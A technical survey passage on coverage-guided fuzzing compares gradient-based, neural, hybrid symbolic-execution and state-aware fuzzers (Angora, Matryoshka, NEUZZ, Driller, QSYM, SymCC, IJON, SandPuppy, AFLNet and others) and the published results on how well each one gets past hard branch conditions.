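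Chen and colleagues ran Angora on 13 programs and found that nested conditions made up between 58% and 96% of those it failed to solve. Part of this reflects how common nested conditions were overall. In `readpng`, 94% of the unsolved conditions were nested, but so were 90% of all conditions. The gap was wider in `file`, where 86% of the unsolved conditions and 44% of all conditions were nested, which suggests that nesting was more of an obstacle there.

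The fuzzer Matryoshka first tries to solve a target condition the way Angora does. If that fails, it looks for earlier conditions that could stop the program from reaching the target, and keeps only those linked to the target by shared input bytes, either directly or through other conditions. In the example, x + y < 3 shares y with the target, and x < 2 shares x with x + y < 3. Matryoshka skips the test of z because it shares no input bytes with these conditions.

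Matryoshka then has three methods. The most cautious changes only bytes that affect none of the linked earlier conditions. Here it has no bytes to change, because y also affects x + y < 3.

If this fails, Matryoshka forces the program to follow the earlier branches regardless of their conditions, and solves the target condition alone. Suppose it finds y = 2. It then runs the program normally, finds that x + y < 3 is false, and tries to satisfy that condition without changing y. Setting x to 0 works. But if it had found y = 3, no value of x would satisfy the earlier condition, and the method would fail.

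The last method solves all the linked conditions together by adding up their distances:

g = max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x + y − 2) + max(0, 2 − y)

Each term is zero if its condition holds. At x = 1 and y = 3, g is 2. Lowering x to 0 reduces g to 1, and lowering y to 2 then reduces it to 0, so all the conditions hold.

Working backwards can also solve a checksum test. In the toy parser, Matryoshka could force the program past the test, solve 3x + y = 1000, and then return to the test with x and y fixed. Adding one to the stored checksum changes its distance from the computed one by one, so this field has a steady slope. The other 21 bytes that the checksum covers also affect the distance, but their slopes look random and could mislead the search.

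Chen and colleagues gave Angora and Matryoshka the same inputs from AFL and ran Matryoshka for five hours with each of its three methods. Matryoshka solved between 172 and 1,794 conditions per program that Angora could not. Forcing the earlier branches was the most effective method overall. On the program `size`, adding up the distances was slow but kept solving new conditions after the other two methods had levelled off.

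In 24-hour tests, the extra conditions Matryoshka solved let it cover more code than Angora on ten of the 13 programs. Coverage was about the same on the other three. Matryoshka's largest lead was on xmllint, another XML tool, where it covered 17% more lines.

### Distances without a useful slope

Gradient descent needs a distance that keeps falling as the input gets closer to a solution. Chen and Chen write that it finds a solution quickly if the distance function always rises, always falls, or is shaped like a single bowl, even if its formula is very complicated. A dip that is not the lowest point still satisfies a condition such as a < b if the distance there is below zero. Equality is harder to satisfy because the distance must be exactly zero.

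A magic value meets these requirements. If a program compares a four-byte number from the file with a constant, the distance falls by one with every step in the right direction. But if the program reduces the comparison to a yes or no before it branches, the slope disappears:

```
match = (bytes[8..11] == 123456789)
if match == 1: ...
```

The value of "match" is 1 for the correct number and 0 for all others, so the distance is 1 almost everywhere. Changing the number from 5 to 6 doesn't affect the distance, and neither does changing it from 123,456,000 to 123,456,001. When all the slopes are zero, Angora picks new values at random. Unless the fuzzer also measures the comparison on the first line, it has to guess all four bytes at once.

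Other distances have slopes that lead the search to a value that doesn't satisfy the condition. Suppose a program multiplies a byte x by 37, divides the result by 256 and checks whether the remainder is 200. When x is 5, the remainder is 185 and the distance is 15. The distance is 52 at x = 4 and 22 at x = 6, so the search stops at 5 and misses the solution, x = 40. As x goes from 0 to 255, the distance rises and falls many times, and a search reaches 40 only if it starts nearby.

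Angora deals with such dips by restarting from a random point. That is enough for a single byte, which has only 256 possible values, but a multi-byte value can have too many dips. A cryptographic hash, such as the one in region B, gives the search no useful slope.

Gradient search can fail on multiplication even without remainders. Han and colleagues give the condition a × b = 0xdeadbeef (about 3.7 billion). If a and b are both near 61,000, adding one to either changes the product by about 61,000, so the search can easily stop close to the constant without reaching it. Their fuzzer instead reconstructs the formula behind a condition and passes it to a constraint solver.

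### Learning a smooth copy of the program

The fuzzer *NEUZZ* (2018) gets its slopes from a neural network, which its paper describes as a smooth approximation of the program's branching behaviour. A real branch switches abruptly from one side to the other, but the network's prediction changes gradually, so the fuzzer can calculate a slope for every input byte.

NEUZZ runs AFL for the first hour to collect inputs, then records which edges each input covers and trains a neural network to predict those edges from the input. It picks an edge, calculates which bytes most strongly affect the prediction, and mutates them. It tries higher and lower values for each byte, and inserts or deletes data at that position.

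MTFuzz, a later fuzzer, trains its network on two more kinds of coverage. One distinguishes calls to the same function from different places in the program, and the other records edges that an input narrowly missed. MTFuzz uses the network to choose the most promising bytes, then tries every value for each.

The developers of these fuzzers reported large gains. On LAVA-M, a benchmark of inserted bugs, NEUZZ's published total was 1,719 bugs, compared with 1,675 for Angora and 10 for AFL. But *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller, 2023) found that NEUZZ usually did worse than AFL on ordinary programs. The study tested six fuzzers on 23 programs and ran each combination 30 times, for 24 hours each time.

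AFL covered more code than NEUZZ on 20 of the 23 programs, and more than PreFuzz, an extension of NEUZZ, on 18. On curl, which transfers data over networks, AFL covered an average of 13,002 edges and NEUZZ covered 8,999. AFL ran on a single processor core, while the neural fuzzers also had a graphics processor. Nicolae and colleagues left out MTFuzz because it requires five different builds of each program.

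They give two main reasons for NEUZZ's poor performance. The training data contain only edges that some input has already covered, so NEUZZ cannot target an uncovered edge and finds new ones only by accident. The network also predicts badly. On the font library harfbuzz, inputs covered an average of 7% of the recorded edges, and when the network predicted that an input would cover an edge, it was right about 7% of the time, which is about as good as random prediction. Its overall accuracy was 93%, but a network that never predicted any coverage would score the same.

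Nicolae and colleagues attribute the earlier results partly to slow test set-ups. Those experiments seem to have passed every input to the program through a file. Modern fuzzers keep the program running and pass inputs through memory, which can be 2 to 20 times as fast. Ordinary fuzzers depend on running huge numbers of inputs, so slow execution hinders them more than it hinders neural fuzzers. The more recent studies of neural fuzzers also did not compare them with AFL++.

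Nicolae and colleagues then rebuilt NEUZZ as an add-on for AFL++, so that the two kinds of mutation could build on each other's results. The new version covered more code than both NEUZZ and PreFuzz on 21 of the 23 programs, but AFL++ without the network still did better on most of them.

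## What does constraint solving add, and what does it cost?

The gradient search above took 23 runs to find values of x and y with 3x + y = 1000. A constraint solver can calculate such values directly from the equation, but a symbolic executor must first derive the equation from the program's instructions, which is far slower than running the program normally. Hybrid fuzzers therefore call the solver only when mutation fails.

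### One round of hybrid fuzzing

Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, in *Driller* (2016), combine AFL with angr, an open-source symbolic executor. Suppose Driller tests the toy parser with a seed that begins "ZZZZ". One round has five steps:

1. AFL mutates the seed without finding new coverage. After a number of failed mutations that depends on the length of the input, Driller treats AFL as stuck.
2. The executor runs the parser symbolically on the seed. It treats the 32 bytes as unknowns but adds the condition that each one equals the seed's byte. Every branch can then go only one way, so the executor follows the seed's path.
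3. At the check for "DEMO", the seed goes to "quit", and no earlier input has gone the other way. The executor temporarily drops the conditions that tie the bytes to the seed, keeps any conditions from earlier branches, and adds the negated one: bytes 0 to 3 must equal "DEMO".
4. The solver returns 68, 69, 77 and 79, the character codes for "D", "E", "M" and "O", and the executor writes a new file that contains them.
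5. AFL runs the file, records a new edge and keeps the file as a seed.

Constraint solving reaches region A in the same way. Suppose the tester has switched off the checksum test, and AFL has a file that begins "DEMO", with x = 10 and y = 400. The executor replays this file, collects the condition 3x + y ≠ 1000 and negates it. The solver might return x = 0 and y = 1000. This takes one symbolic run and one query, whereas guessing would take an average of 65,536 attempts.

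The executor sends the solver every condition along the path, so any solution it finds also satisfies the earlier conditions. For the nested example from the previous section, it would return the only possible answer, x = 0, y = 2 and z = 1111.

Driller replays only those AFL files that were the first to take some edge or the first to reach a new range of loop counts. Once the executor has found a way past a condition, it explores a short distance beyond it, because many checks have several parts and AFL might otherwise get stuck again immediately.

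### Path explosion

Without a fuzzer to choose the paths, a symbolic executor can easily have too many to follow. Stephens and colleagues give the example of a program that reads 100 characters and has a bug that appears only if exactly 25 of them are "B". The executor has to consider both "B" and "not B" for each character, so it can end up with 2^100 states, or about 10^30.

AFL does not have to examine all these combinations. It keeps files with more and more "B"s as its counters move into new ranges. But all counts from 16 to 31 fall into one range, so AFL has to get from 16 to exactly 25 without further feedback.

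Suppose the program also requires a four-byte constant after the 100 characters. AFL can find a file with 25 "B"s but is very unlikely to guess the constant. Driller replays that file, follows a single path instead of 2^100, and uses the solver to find the constant.

Earlier tools explored paths differently. DART, one of the first practical concolic executors, added recording code to a program's C source, while SAGE, developed at Microsoft, worked on compiled programs. Both followed one run at a time and derived new inputs from it. KLEE instead splits the program's state at each branch and keeps both copies. This avoids running the program from the start for every path, but KLEE has to store all the copies and decide which to continue. Poeplau and Francillon explain in *Symbolic execution with SymCC* that path explosion is much worse for tools that work this way, because a concolic executor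 can write a new input to disk and discard it from memory.

A concolic executor without a fuzzer has to run each new input symbolically, and the number of inputs grows exponentially. Stephens and colleagues argue that earlier tools wasted most of this effort on conditions that a fuzzer could have met with less computation. Among 77 papers published up to 2016, Ognawala and colleagues found 43 that proposed new techniques for symbolic execution and only nine that combined it with fuzzing, including Driller and TaintScope.

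### Driller on the Cyber Grand Challenge programs

In the qualifying event of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, the contest that supplied test programs for VUzzer and REDQUEEN, automated systems had 24 hours to find inputs that crashed 131 programs. Stephens and colleagues left out five programs that consist of several communicating parts and tested the other 126 with AFL alone, a symbolic executor alone, and Driller. They ran each method on each program until the program crashed or 24 hours had passed.

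Driller, which combines AFL with a symbolic executor, crashed 77 programs. Run separately, AFL crashed 68 and the symbolic executor 16. Those made up 71 different programs, so only the combination crashed the other six.

AFL failed to crash 58 programs. It kept finding new coverage in 17 of them and got stuck in the other 41. The solver produced new inputs for only 13 of those 41, and nine of the 13 then crashed.

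In the 13 programs where the solver helped, a few inputs made a large difference. AFL's first run found 28% of all the edges that Driller eventually covered. The executor found another 15%, and AFL found the remaining 57% by mutating the executor's inputs.

One of these programs builds a model of an electrical circuit from a design that the user sends. AFL covered 58 basic blocks and then stopped finding new ones, because the program requires a four-byte number, either 13980 or 809110, to select a mode. The solver supplied both numbers. AFL soon got stuck at another check, and once the solver had supplied an input that passed it, AFL found 271 more blocks, mostly in the code that reads the design. A third call to the solver reached 74 blocks that add components such as 15-amp and 20-amp circuit breakers, which the program also identifies by four-byte numbers. AFL then mutated these inputs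 until the program crashed, about two and a quarter hours after the start.

AFL alone and Driller each had four cores per program for fuzzing, but Driller could also use a shared pool of 64 cores for symbolic execution. Divided among the 41 programs on which fuzzing got stuck, the pool adds fewer than two cores per program, which probably explains little of the difference in results.

A more important limitation is that AFL could not copy operands. The mode numbers in the circuit program are ordinary magic values, so a fuzzer such as REDQUEEN could probably have found them without a solver. The nine extra crashes therefore measure how much solving adds to blind mutation, but not to a current fuzzer.

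Driller's total of 77 equals that of the contest's best team. Stephens and colleagues caution that this comparison is only indicative, because they had time to refine their tool, while the team worked under contest conditions.

### Faster symbolic execution

Symbolic execution can be slow even without path explosion and constraint solving, which researchers usually blamed for its slowness. In *QSYM*, Yun, Lee and colleagues ran programs in symbolic executors along a single path, with no solving. The Linux utility md5sum took 32 seconds in KLEE, compared with 0.014 seconds normally. They reported that KLEE was about 3,000 times slower than normal execution and angr more than 321,000 times slower.

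The same was true of Driller. On the Cyber Grand Challenge programs, it spent 70% of its time executing instructions symbolically and 27% saving snapshots of the program's state. That left about 3% for everything else, including the solver.

KLEE and angr are slow partly because they translate the program into a simpler intermediate language and interpret the result. This makes the tools much easier to write, since KLEE's intermediate language has only 62 instructions, compared with 1,795 for Intel's 64-bit processors. But angr's translation produces, on average, 4.7 times as many instructions as the original program. Angr also handles a whole basic block symbolically if any part of it depends on the input. Yun and colleagues found that only 30% of the instructions in such blocks needed to be handled symbolically in four open-source programs.

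QSYM lets the processor run the machine code directly and adds symbolic calculations only to the instructions that use data from the input. After adjusting for angr's translation, it executed only a fifth as many instructions symbolically as Driller did. QSYM also doesn't use snapshots. They help when an executor explores both sides of the same branch, but a fuzzer's seeds usually take different paths, so a snapshot from one is of little use for another.

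Calls to the operating system cause another problem, because an executor that interprets a program needs its own model of what each call does. angr supported only 22 of the 337 system calls in version 2.6 of the Linux kernel. Its model of mmap, which loads a file into memory, returned empty memory instead of the file's contents. Because of such gaps, Driller could not test five of the 11 real programs that Yun and colleagues tried. QSYM makes the real call instead. It has no formula for what the call does, so some of its new inputs fail to reach the intended branch. The fuzzer tries every input and discards those that fail.

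Yun and colleagues compared QSYM with Driller on the same 126 contest programs. They started each tool from an input known to trigger the program's bug, because such inputs go deep into the program. They then measured how much additional code each tool covered in five minutes. QSYM covered more in 104 programs and Driller in 18. QSYM still led in 98 when they let Driller run for 30 minutes. Driller did best where several nested conditions came soon after the start of the program, since its snapshots saved time there. The test does not show which tool finds more bugs, because every starting input already triggered one.

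SymCC, Poeplau and Francillon's tool, makes execution faster still. QSYM has to add its symbolic calculations every time the program runs, but SymCC compiles them into the program once. For a function that checks whether a is twice b, SymCC adds instructions that create the formula "a = 2b". The program skips these instructions when neither number comes from the input.

Poeplau and Francillon tested SymCC on 116 of the contest programs. When they marked no data as symbolic, SymCC was 28 times faster than QSYM on average. With symbolic input it was ten times faster than QSYM and 12 times faster than KLEE, which could run only 56 of the programs. The lead over QSYM was smaller with symbolic input, probably because both tools used QSYM's code to simplify and solve conditions and so spent similar amounts of time on that part.

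The extra speed also led to more coverage in real software. Poeplau and Francillon ran two copies of AFL alongside either SymCC or QSYM for 24 hours, and repeated this 30 times. SymCC reached significantly higher coverage than QSYM, and it generally gained the most on programs where it ran much faster. It also found two vulnerabilities in OpenJPEG, an image library that other fuzzers had already tested heavily.

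| Tool | How it follows the program | What it improved | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART | Recording code in the source | Follows one real run instead of every path | Works only on C programs |
| SAGE | Concolic execution of compiled programs | Needs no source code | Spends time on conditions a fuzzer could meet |
| KLEE | Interprets intermediate code and splits at branches | Avoids rerunning the program for each path | Has to store and choose between many states |
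| Driller | Interprets selected seeds from a stuck fuzzer | Leaves most paths to the fuzzer | Very slow execution, few system calls |
| QSYM | Adds symbolic calculations to machine code as it runs | Faster execution, real system calls | Intel-type processors only, no symbolic floating-point arithmetic |
| SymCC | Compiles symbolic calculations into the program | Even faster execution | Needs source code or the compiler's intermediate code |

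SynFuzz, the fuzzer by Han and colleagues, avoids following the full calculation. Its taint labels record which operations the program applied to the input, but not the constants. For region A, they would show that the program multiplied x by some number, added y and compared the result with another number. SynFuzz looks for a complete formula that agrees with the runs it has observed, then uses the solver to find an input that should take the other branch. If the program does not take that branch, the run rules out the formula and SynFuzz tries another. The search is practical because most formulas are short; in Han and colleagues' tests, 90% had fewer than 40 operations.

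### Conditions that the solver cannot solve

Faster execution produces more conditions, but the solver may be unable to solve them. Solving time can grow exponentially with the size of the formula, and every branch along a path can add to the formula. Decompression code is especially difficult. The Linux utility `file`, for example, can decompress a file to identify its contents. Yun and colleagues found that an executor that enters this code spends its time building formulas for the decompression and never reaches the rest of the program. Even if the executor finished, the solver would be unlikely to solve the resulting formulas.

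QSYM therefore reduces its work on code that runs repeatedly. Once it has executed a basic block many times, it builds new formulas only when the count reaches a power of two, with some adjustments to avoid skipping too much. Yun and colleagues tested this on 19 files for four programs, limiting each file to five minutes. Skipping repeated blocks reduced the total time from 94 minutes to 64 and raised the newly covered code from 11.8% to 13.2%.

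Other conditions are simple on their own, but no input can satisfy them together with the earlier conditions on the path. `file` also tests whether a character is ordinary text, with a code from 32 to 126, and later whether the same character has the code 127, which marks the start of a Linux executable. If that character is an "A" in the seed, the executor records the condition that its code is from 32 to 126. When the executor then tries to make the code 127, the solver correctly reports that this is impossible. But the second test does not depend on the result of the first, so a file with the code 127 would reach it by another path.

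In such cases, QSYM drops all the earlier conditions and solves only the last one, a technique Yun and colleagues call optimistic solving. Here it returns 127, which works. If the earlier conditions matter, the new file takes a different path through the program, and the fuzzer discards it after a single run.

On LAVA-M, the benchmark of inserted bugs, QSYM found more bugs in all four programs with optimistic solving than without it. Yun and colleagues also tried keeping one or more of the earlier conditions, but this did not find more bugs and usually took longer.

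Optimistic solving would not get QSYM past the toy parser's checksum, though. Programs usually calculate a CRC-32 by using each input byte to look up a number in a table. *Fuzzing Symbolic Expressions* (Borzacchiello, Coppa and Demetrescu, 2021) explains that QSYM simplifies such lookups by fixing the position in the table to its value in the current run. This also fixes the input byte. By the time the parser reaches the test for region A, all 24 bytes under the checksum have fixed values, including x and y, so the solver finds no solution. Optimistic solving then returns x = 0 and y = 1000, but the checksum no longer matches, so the parser rejects the file.

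### Approximate solving

A fuzzer rarely needs a solver to prove that a condition has no solution, because it can move on to another branch. Borzacchiello and colleagues therefore replace the exact solver with Fuzzy-Sat, which looks for solutions by mutating the input. Fuzzy-Sat has an advantage over an ordinary fuzzer because it can use the formulas to work out which bytes a condition uses, which constants it contains and what ranges earlier conditions allow. It can also test a mutation by evaluating the formula, without running the program.

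Fuzzy-Sat starts from the seed that the executor replayed. This seed already satisfies every condition on the path except the negated one, so a small change may be enough. Fuzzy-Sat first mutates only the bytes that appear in the negated condition. If a mutation satisfies that condition but breaks an earlier one, Fuzzy-Sat keeps the new bytes fixed and mutates other bytes that appear in the broken condition.

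Matryoshka can solve the nested example in the same order, y then x, but it has to run the program to measure each change. If Fuzzy-Sat cannot satisfy all the conditions, it can fall back on optimistic solving.

Fuzzy-Sat may miss a solution that an exact solver would find, so its failure to find one does not show that the branch is unreachable. Borzacchiello and colleagues nevertheless report that QSYM found more bugs on LAVA-M with Fuzzy-Sat than with Z3, the exact solver it normally uses. They also built a hybrid fuzzer, Fuzzolic, around Fuzzy-Sat. In their tests on 12 real programs, Fuzzolic reached higher coverage than AFL++, Eclipser and QSYM.

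Other approximate methods use the structure of the conditions. JFS turns a formula into a small program that reaches a certain point only if its input satisfies the formula, then runs an ordinary fuzzer on that program. According to Borzacchiello and colleagues, JFS works well for floating-point numbers, which exact solvers find difficult, but does worse than exact solvers on integers. Pangolin represents the possible solutions as a many-sided shape and picks points from it. Trident works out the range each value can take, so the exact solver has less to search.

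### Is solving worthwhile when copying is enough?

Aschermann and colleagues developed REDQUEEN as an alternative to symbolic execution that needs less computation. It outperformed KLEE on the binutils programs, but KLEE works without a fuzzer, so this result is only weak evidence of how REDQUEEN compares with hybrid fuzzers.

LAVA-M allows a more direct comparison. On its largest program, `who`, REDQUEEN found 2,462 bugs and QSYM found 1,238, according to results Han and colleagues collected from each tool's own paper. SynFuzz found 2,218. Again, the figures come from different machines, and the benchmark favours operand copying.

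The results of the Cyber Grand Challenge also favour fuzzing. According to Han and colleagues, fuzzers found most of the bugs for the finalists, though Poeplau and Francillon note that all three winning teams in the final relied on symbolic execution as well as other methods.

The best evidence for constraint solving comes from conditions that combine several values. Yun and colleagues found a bug in ffmpeg, a widely used video program, that can be reached only when such a condition is met. Among other requirements, four numbers must be multiples of 16, and several pairs of coordinates must agree in all their higher bits. The program mixes these values with bit operations and compares the result with zero, so the required numbers do not appear in the trace for a fuzzer to copy. QSYM met the condition by changing seven bytes of an existing file, and AFL then reached the bug.

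This was one of 13 new bugs that QSYM found in eight programs that AFL or OSS-Fuzz had already tested. QSYM ran for three hours on a single workstation, while OSS-Fuzz used hundreds of servers. But not all 13 bugs are evidence against operand copying. Yun and colleagues attribute the five in the audio library audiofile to magic values that had stopped AFL, and seven others to complex conditions. Those seven include a bug in `file` whose conditions are mostly comparisons with fixed values such as the string "GNU". Plain AFL could also find the remaining bug, in tcpdump, although it took three hours longer. REDQUEEN appeared after QSYM, so the QSYM tests do not show how many of these bugs REDQUEEN would have found.

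Seeds affect the result too. Yun and colleagues tested the PNG library libpng for six hours with between zero and 141 sample images. They compared three copies of AFL with two copies plus QSYM, giving each setup three processor cores. When the only seed was a file of 256 "A"s, AFL made little progress, while QSYM covered more than 20% of the code. That was three percentage points more than AFL covered with a fifth of the sample images.

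Much of this lead came from magic values, which operand copying can also supply. But QSYM still helped when the fuzzers started with all 141 images. None of the images contained a histogram block, an optional part of a PNG file that must come after the colour palette and before the image data. QSYM produced one that the library accepted.

A fuzzer can use both methods and first try the one that takes less computation. Fuzzy-Sat already does something similar within a single query by checking whether an operand comes directly from the input.

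## How does a fuzzer reach states that need a long sequence of steps?

The toy parser enters region C only after five command bytes in a fixed order have raised the variable "state" to 5. The methods in the previous sections do not help much. The final test compares "state" with 5, but the value of "state" comes from a table, so the file contains no copy of it for the fuzzer to overwrite. Small changes to a wrong sequence almost never change the final value, so gradient search has no slope to follow. QSYM would fix each table lookup to its value in the current run, which also fixes the command bytes. Even with the checksum test switched off, a blind guess at the five bytes succeeds once in 2^40 runs, which would take about three and a half years at 10,000 runs a second.

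### Every branch covered, most states unvisited

A program's state is all the values in its memory and registers, plus what the operating system holds for it, such as open files. Branch coverage records which way each "if" went but not the values the program held at the time. In the toy parser, "state" can take six values, but a single input file covers the whole command loop.

Some of REDQUEEN's developers studied this problem with a maze game. Their paper, *IJON* (Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues, 2020), describes how a human analyst can help a fuzzer get through such programs.

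The player moves through the maze with four letters, one for each direction, so a few inputs cover every movement branch. The program stores the player's position in two variables, x and y, and a player one step from the exit produces the same coverage as one at the start. The player can also walk backwards or stand still, which creates so many paths that even the symbolic executor KLEE fails to solve the maze.

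A fuzzer can build up a long sequence step by step if it keeps one input for each new state it reaches. The docs.rs documentation for *afl 0.18.1*, a package for fuzzing Rust programs, includes a 31 × 31 maze whose listed solution has about 150 moves. The four letters used for moves can form about 10^90 strings of that length, but the maze has only 961 squares, so a fuzzer that keeps one input per square needs to store at most 961 inputs.

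Coverage would be enough if the program stored the position in its control flow. *Fuzzle* (Lee, Kim and Cha) generates test programs that encode the moves through a maze as a chain of function calls. Each further call runs new code, so an ordinary fuzzer can detect the progress.

The gap between covering code and reaching the right state also appears in real software. *AIJON* (Vadayath, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Magma, a benchmark that puts 138 bugs modelled on real ones into nine open-source projects. Magma records when a fuzzer reaches the faulty code and when the program's values also meet the condition that triggers the bug. AFL++ reached 72 of the bugs within 24 hours but triggered only 38 of them in ten runs.

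### What hit counts reveal

AFL gets some information about state from its hit counts, which record how often a run takes each edge. It sorts the counts into ranges such as 4–7 and 8–15. Each range has its own bit in the edge's one-byte entry in the map, and AFL keeps an input that sets a bit no earlier input has set.

Suppose another parser reads ten commands and leaves its loop at the first wrong one, so the number of passes through the loop equals the number of correct commands. AFL keeps the first files with one, two, three and four correct commands, but it doesn't keep the first file with five, because it groups counts from four to seven together. To reach the next group, which starts at eight, the fuzzer has to guess four more bytes at once, which takes 4.3 billion runs on average. Hit counts don't help in the toy parser, because its loop always runs five times.

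Hit counts also ignore order. A server might handle "hello" and "login" messages in separate branches of one loop. Two inputs that send these messages in opposite orders can produce the same edges and counts, even though only one order logs the user in.

### Showing the state to the fuzzer

IJON lets an analyst add annotations to the source code that write chosen values into AFL's coverage map. For the toy parser, one extra line is enough:

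```
for i in 0..4:
    state = TABLE[state][bytes[27+i]]
    IJON_SET(hash(i, state))
```

The new line marks a map entry for each combination of loop step and state. When the fuzzer first gets the first command right, the entry for state 1 after the first step is new, so the fuzzer keeps the file. It then needs to find only the second command, and it finds the rest one at a time in the same way. Each command takes 256 tries on average if the fuzzer always changes the right byte, so all five take about 5 × 256 = 1,280 tries. If it overwrites one random byte of the 32-byte file in each run, it needs about 41,000 runs, or four seconds.

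The annotation includes the step number because recording the state alone could make the fuzzer discard a useful file. Suppose the first file to reach state 1 has the correct command in its last byte, leaving no bytes for the other four commands. The fuzzer would keep that file, then discard a later one with the correct command in its first byte if that file also reached only state 1. With the step number included, the fuzzer keeps both files, and there are still at most 20 combinations to record.

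The same idea solves the maze if the annotation combines x and y. The IJON paper, as quoted in the reading notes *论文精读:IJON* (2024), explains that in a maze with dead ends, the player may have to move away from the exit to reach it, so rewarding a higher x or a higher y alone can leave the fuzzer stuck.

When the analyst cannot tell which variables matter, the program can keep a log of the messages it has processed. IJON counts each new sequence of up to four successful messages as new coverage, so "hello, login" and "login, hello" count separately.

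Other programs have too many states to record one by one. For these, IJON-MAX keeps the input that gives the highest value of a chosen variable and discards inputs that give lower values. Aschermann and colleagues used it to play Super Mario Bros., in which the player runs from left to right through each level. They set the fuzzer to maximize Mario's x coordinate. It finished levels and found at least two glitches known to players who compete for the fastest time.

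Vadayath and colleagues repeated the game experiment on 28 levels, with three eight-hour trials for each. They compared the original annotations with a set written by the language model GPT-4.1, but did not rerun the game without annotations. The fuzzer solved the same 18 levels with both sets, and the ratio of their solving times averaged 0.96. The ratio ranged from 0.34 to 4.34 on individual levels, so three trials give only a rough comparison.

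According to Vadayath and colleagues, the original IJON work also found ten vulnerabilities that AFL, REDQUEEN, QSYM and T-Fuzz had missed in the DARPA contest programs. In another program, Aschermann and colleagues annotated a length variable without working out how the program calculated it, and the fuzzer triggered an integer overflow within minutes. The analyst still has to inspect the coverage and find the obstacle, and needs access to the source code.

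### Finding the state automatically

In *SandPuppy*, Paliath, Trickel and colleagues replace the analyst with a program that chooses which variables to expose. SandPuppy first fuzzes the target for a fixed time and records every value each integer variable takes, then looks for a few common patterns.

One pattern SandPuppy looks for is the counter. SandPuppy splits a variable's history into stretches in which it counts up or down, then divides the absolute difference between the numbers of rising and falling stretches by the total number of stretches. A variable that rises in nine stretches and falls in one scores 0.8, and a consistent counter scores close to 1. SandPuppy ignores counters that run through the same values every time. For the others, it rewards inputs that reach a higher count, such as a file with more records.

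Another pattern is a variable that holds one of a fixed list of values, such as a message type. The program often changes it once for each item in the input, so SandPuppy checks whether the number of changes rises with the input's size. SandPuppy also looks for related variables, such as x and y in the maze, and exposes their combined value.

After choosing the variables, SandPuppy builds several versions of the program with different annotations, because too many values in one map would collide. It fuzzes these versions in parallel, shares the inputs between them, and uses the results to look for more variables.

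These rules can miss a variable that matters. If a variable has only ever been 0 or 1, SandPuppy treats it as a yes-or-no value and leaves it out, because coverage usually tracks such values well enough. If the first fuzzing run on the toy parser never got past one correct command, "state" would only have been 0 or 1, and SandPuppy would ignore it.

Paliath and colleagues report that SandPuppy solved mazes and Mario levels without human help. On real programs, including jsoncpp and readelf, it generally covered more code than AFL, AFL++, laf-intel and REDQUEEN. It also found ten previously unknown vulnerabilities in PcapPlusPlus, a library for processing network traffic, and one in dmg2img, which converts disk images.

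Fioraldi uses unusual combinations of values as feedback instead of choosing individual variables. The prototype, InvsCov, runs the program on inputs from an earlier fuzzing run and learns rules that held every time, called likely invariants. A rule might be that one variable never exceeds another in a certain block of code. During the next fuzzing run, InvsCov counts an edge as new if the program breaks one of these rules when it takes that edge.

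A broken rule isn't necessarily a bug, because the rules only describe the inputs seen so far. In the toy parser, InvsCov might learn that "state" is always 0. The first correct command would break this rule, so the fuzzer would keep the file. But the second correct command would break the same rule again, so if this were the only rule, the fuzzer would get no further feedback until it learned new ones. Fioraldi built InvsCov on top of AFL++ as an addition to edge coverage, and found that it improved bug-finding on some targets.

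### Servers and other stateful systems

A network server's replies often reveal part of its state. An FTP server, for example, answers a user name with code 331, which means a password is required, and a correct password with code 230, which means the user is logged in. AFLNet, which Pham, Böhme and Roychoudhury published in 2020, uses such reply codes to guide fuzzing.

AFLNet starts from recorded exchanges between a client and a server, and builds a graph of states from the server's response codes. To test FTP commands that work only after login, it chooses the state marked 230, the code for a successful login. It sends the recorded messages that lead to that state and mutates the ones that follow, so it doesn't have to guess the login again for every test. It keeps a sequence that reaches new program code or produces a new transition between states.

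Reply codes indicate a server's state only roughly, though, because a server may send the same code in several states. Two later fuzzers look inside the server instead. StateAFL compares the contents of long-lived memory after each message, while SGFuzz tracks variables that hold one of a list of named values.

Replaying the opening messages for every test is slow. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (Ichikawa, 2025) describes snapshot fuzzing, which saves the program's state once and restores it before each test. ItyFuzz, a fuzzer for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), mutates the saved state as well as the transactions it sends.

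Ichikawa's own fuzzer, MTCFuzz, handles state that is spread across two programs. An operating system and the firmware beneath it exchange data, and if the firmware accepts a value it should have rejected, the operating system may crash later. A fuzzer that measures code coverage in only one of them can miss the steps in the other. MTCFuzz runs both in a virtual machine, uses memory addresses to tell which program each executed block of code belongs to, and keeps inputs that reach new code in either. It found a previously unknown vulnerability, CVE-2025-40031.

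### When there is too much state

A fuzzer could automate all this by treating every new value in memory as progress. Fioraldi writes that this gives a better picture of the program's state but finds bugs less efficiently, because the number of distinct results rises sharply. A four-byte counter can take 4.3 billion values. If the fuzzer saved an input for each new value, it would spend its time on near-identical seeds.

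Even a message log can produce too many states. Five message types allow 780 sequences of one to four messages, while 20 types allow 168,420, more than the 65,536 entries in AFL's map. IJON also has an annotation that records every edge separately for each state, and Aschermann and colleagues warn that too many states will overwhelm the fuzzer with inputs.

One remedy is to keep the extra seeds out of the main search. RUB-SysSec's *IJON SPACE EXPLORER*, the guide to IJON, recommends running the tool alongside ordinary fuzzers, which ignore the intermediate inputs and pick up an input once it gets past the obstacle.

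Vadayath and colleagues followed this advice in the Magma experiment, but the annotations did not help overall. They annotated the code around the 72 bugs that AFL++ had reached, using Magma's records of where each bug was and what triggered it. They ran one annotated fuzzer and one plain copy of AFL++ together for 24 hours, ten times per program, and compared them with two plain copies.

AFL++ alone triggered 38 bugs. With annotations written by people, the fuzzers triggered 37, missing three of the 38 but finding two others. With annotations from language models, they triggered 34. Of the 35 bugs triggered both by AFL++ alone and with human annotations, only 14 were triggered faster with the annotations. The test favoured annotations, because an analyst looking for unknown bugs would not know where they are or what conditions trigger them.

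Magma's counts of how often the fuzzers reached each bug suggest why. The human annotations drew effort to some parts of a program and away from others:

| Bug | Times reached by AFL++ | Times reached with annotations | Result with annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| XML003 | Almost 7 million | Almost 400,000 | Never triggered |
| SSL009 | 519,547 | 272,911 | Triggered hours later |
| SSL016 | Almost 18 million | Over 1 billion | Took effort away from SSL009 |

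The fuzzer also kept reaching bugs it had already found. It reached one bug in the image library LibTIFF about 4 million times before first triggering it, and almost 64 million times by the end of the day.

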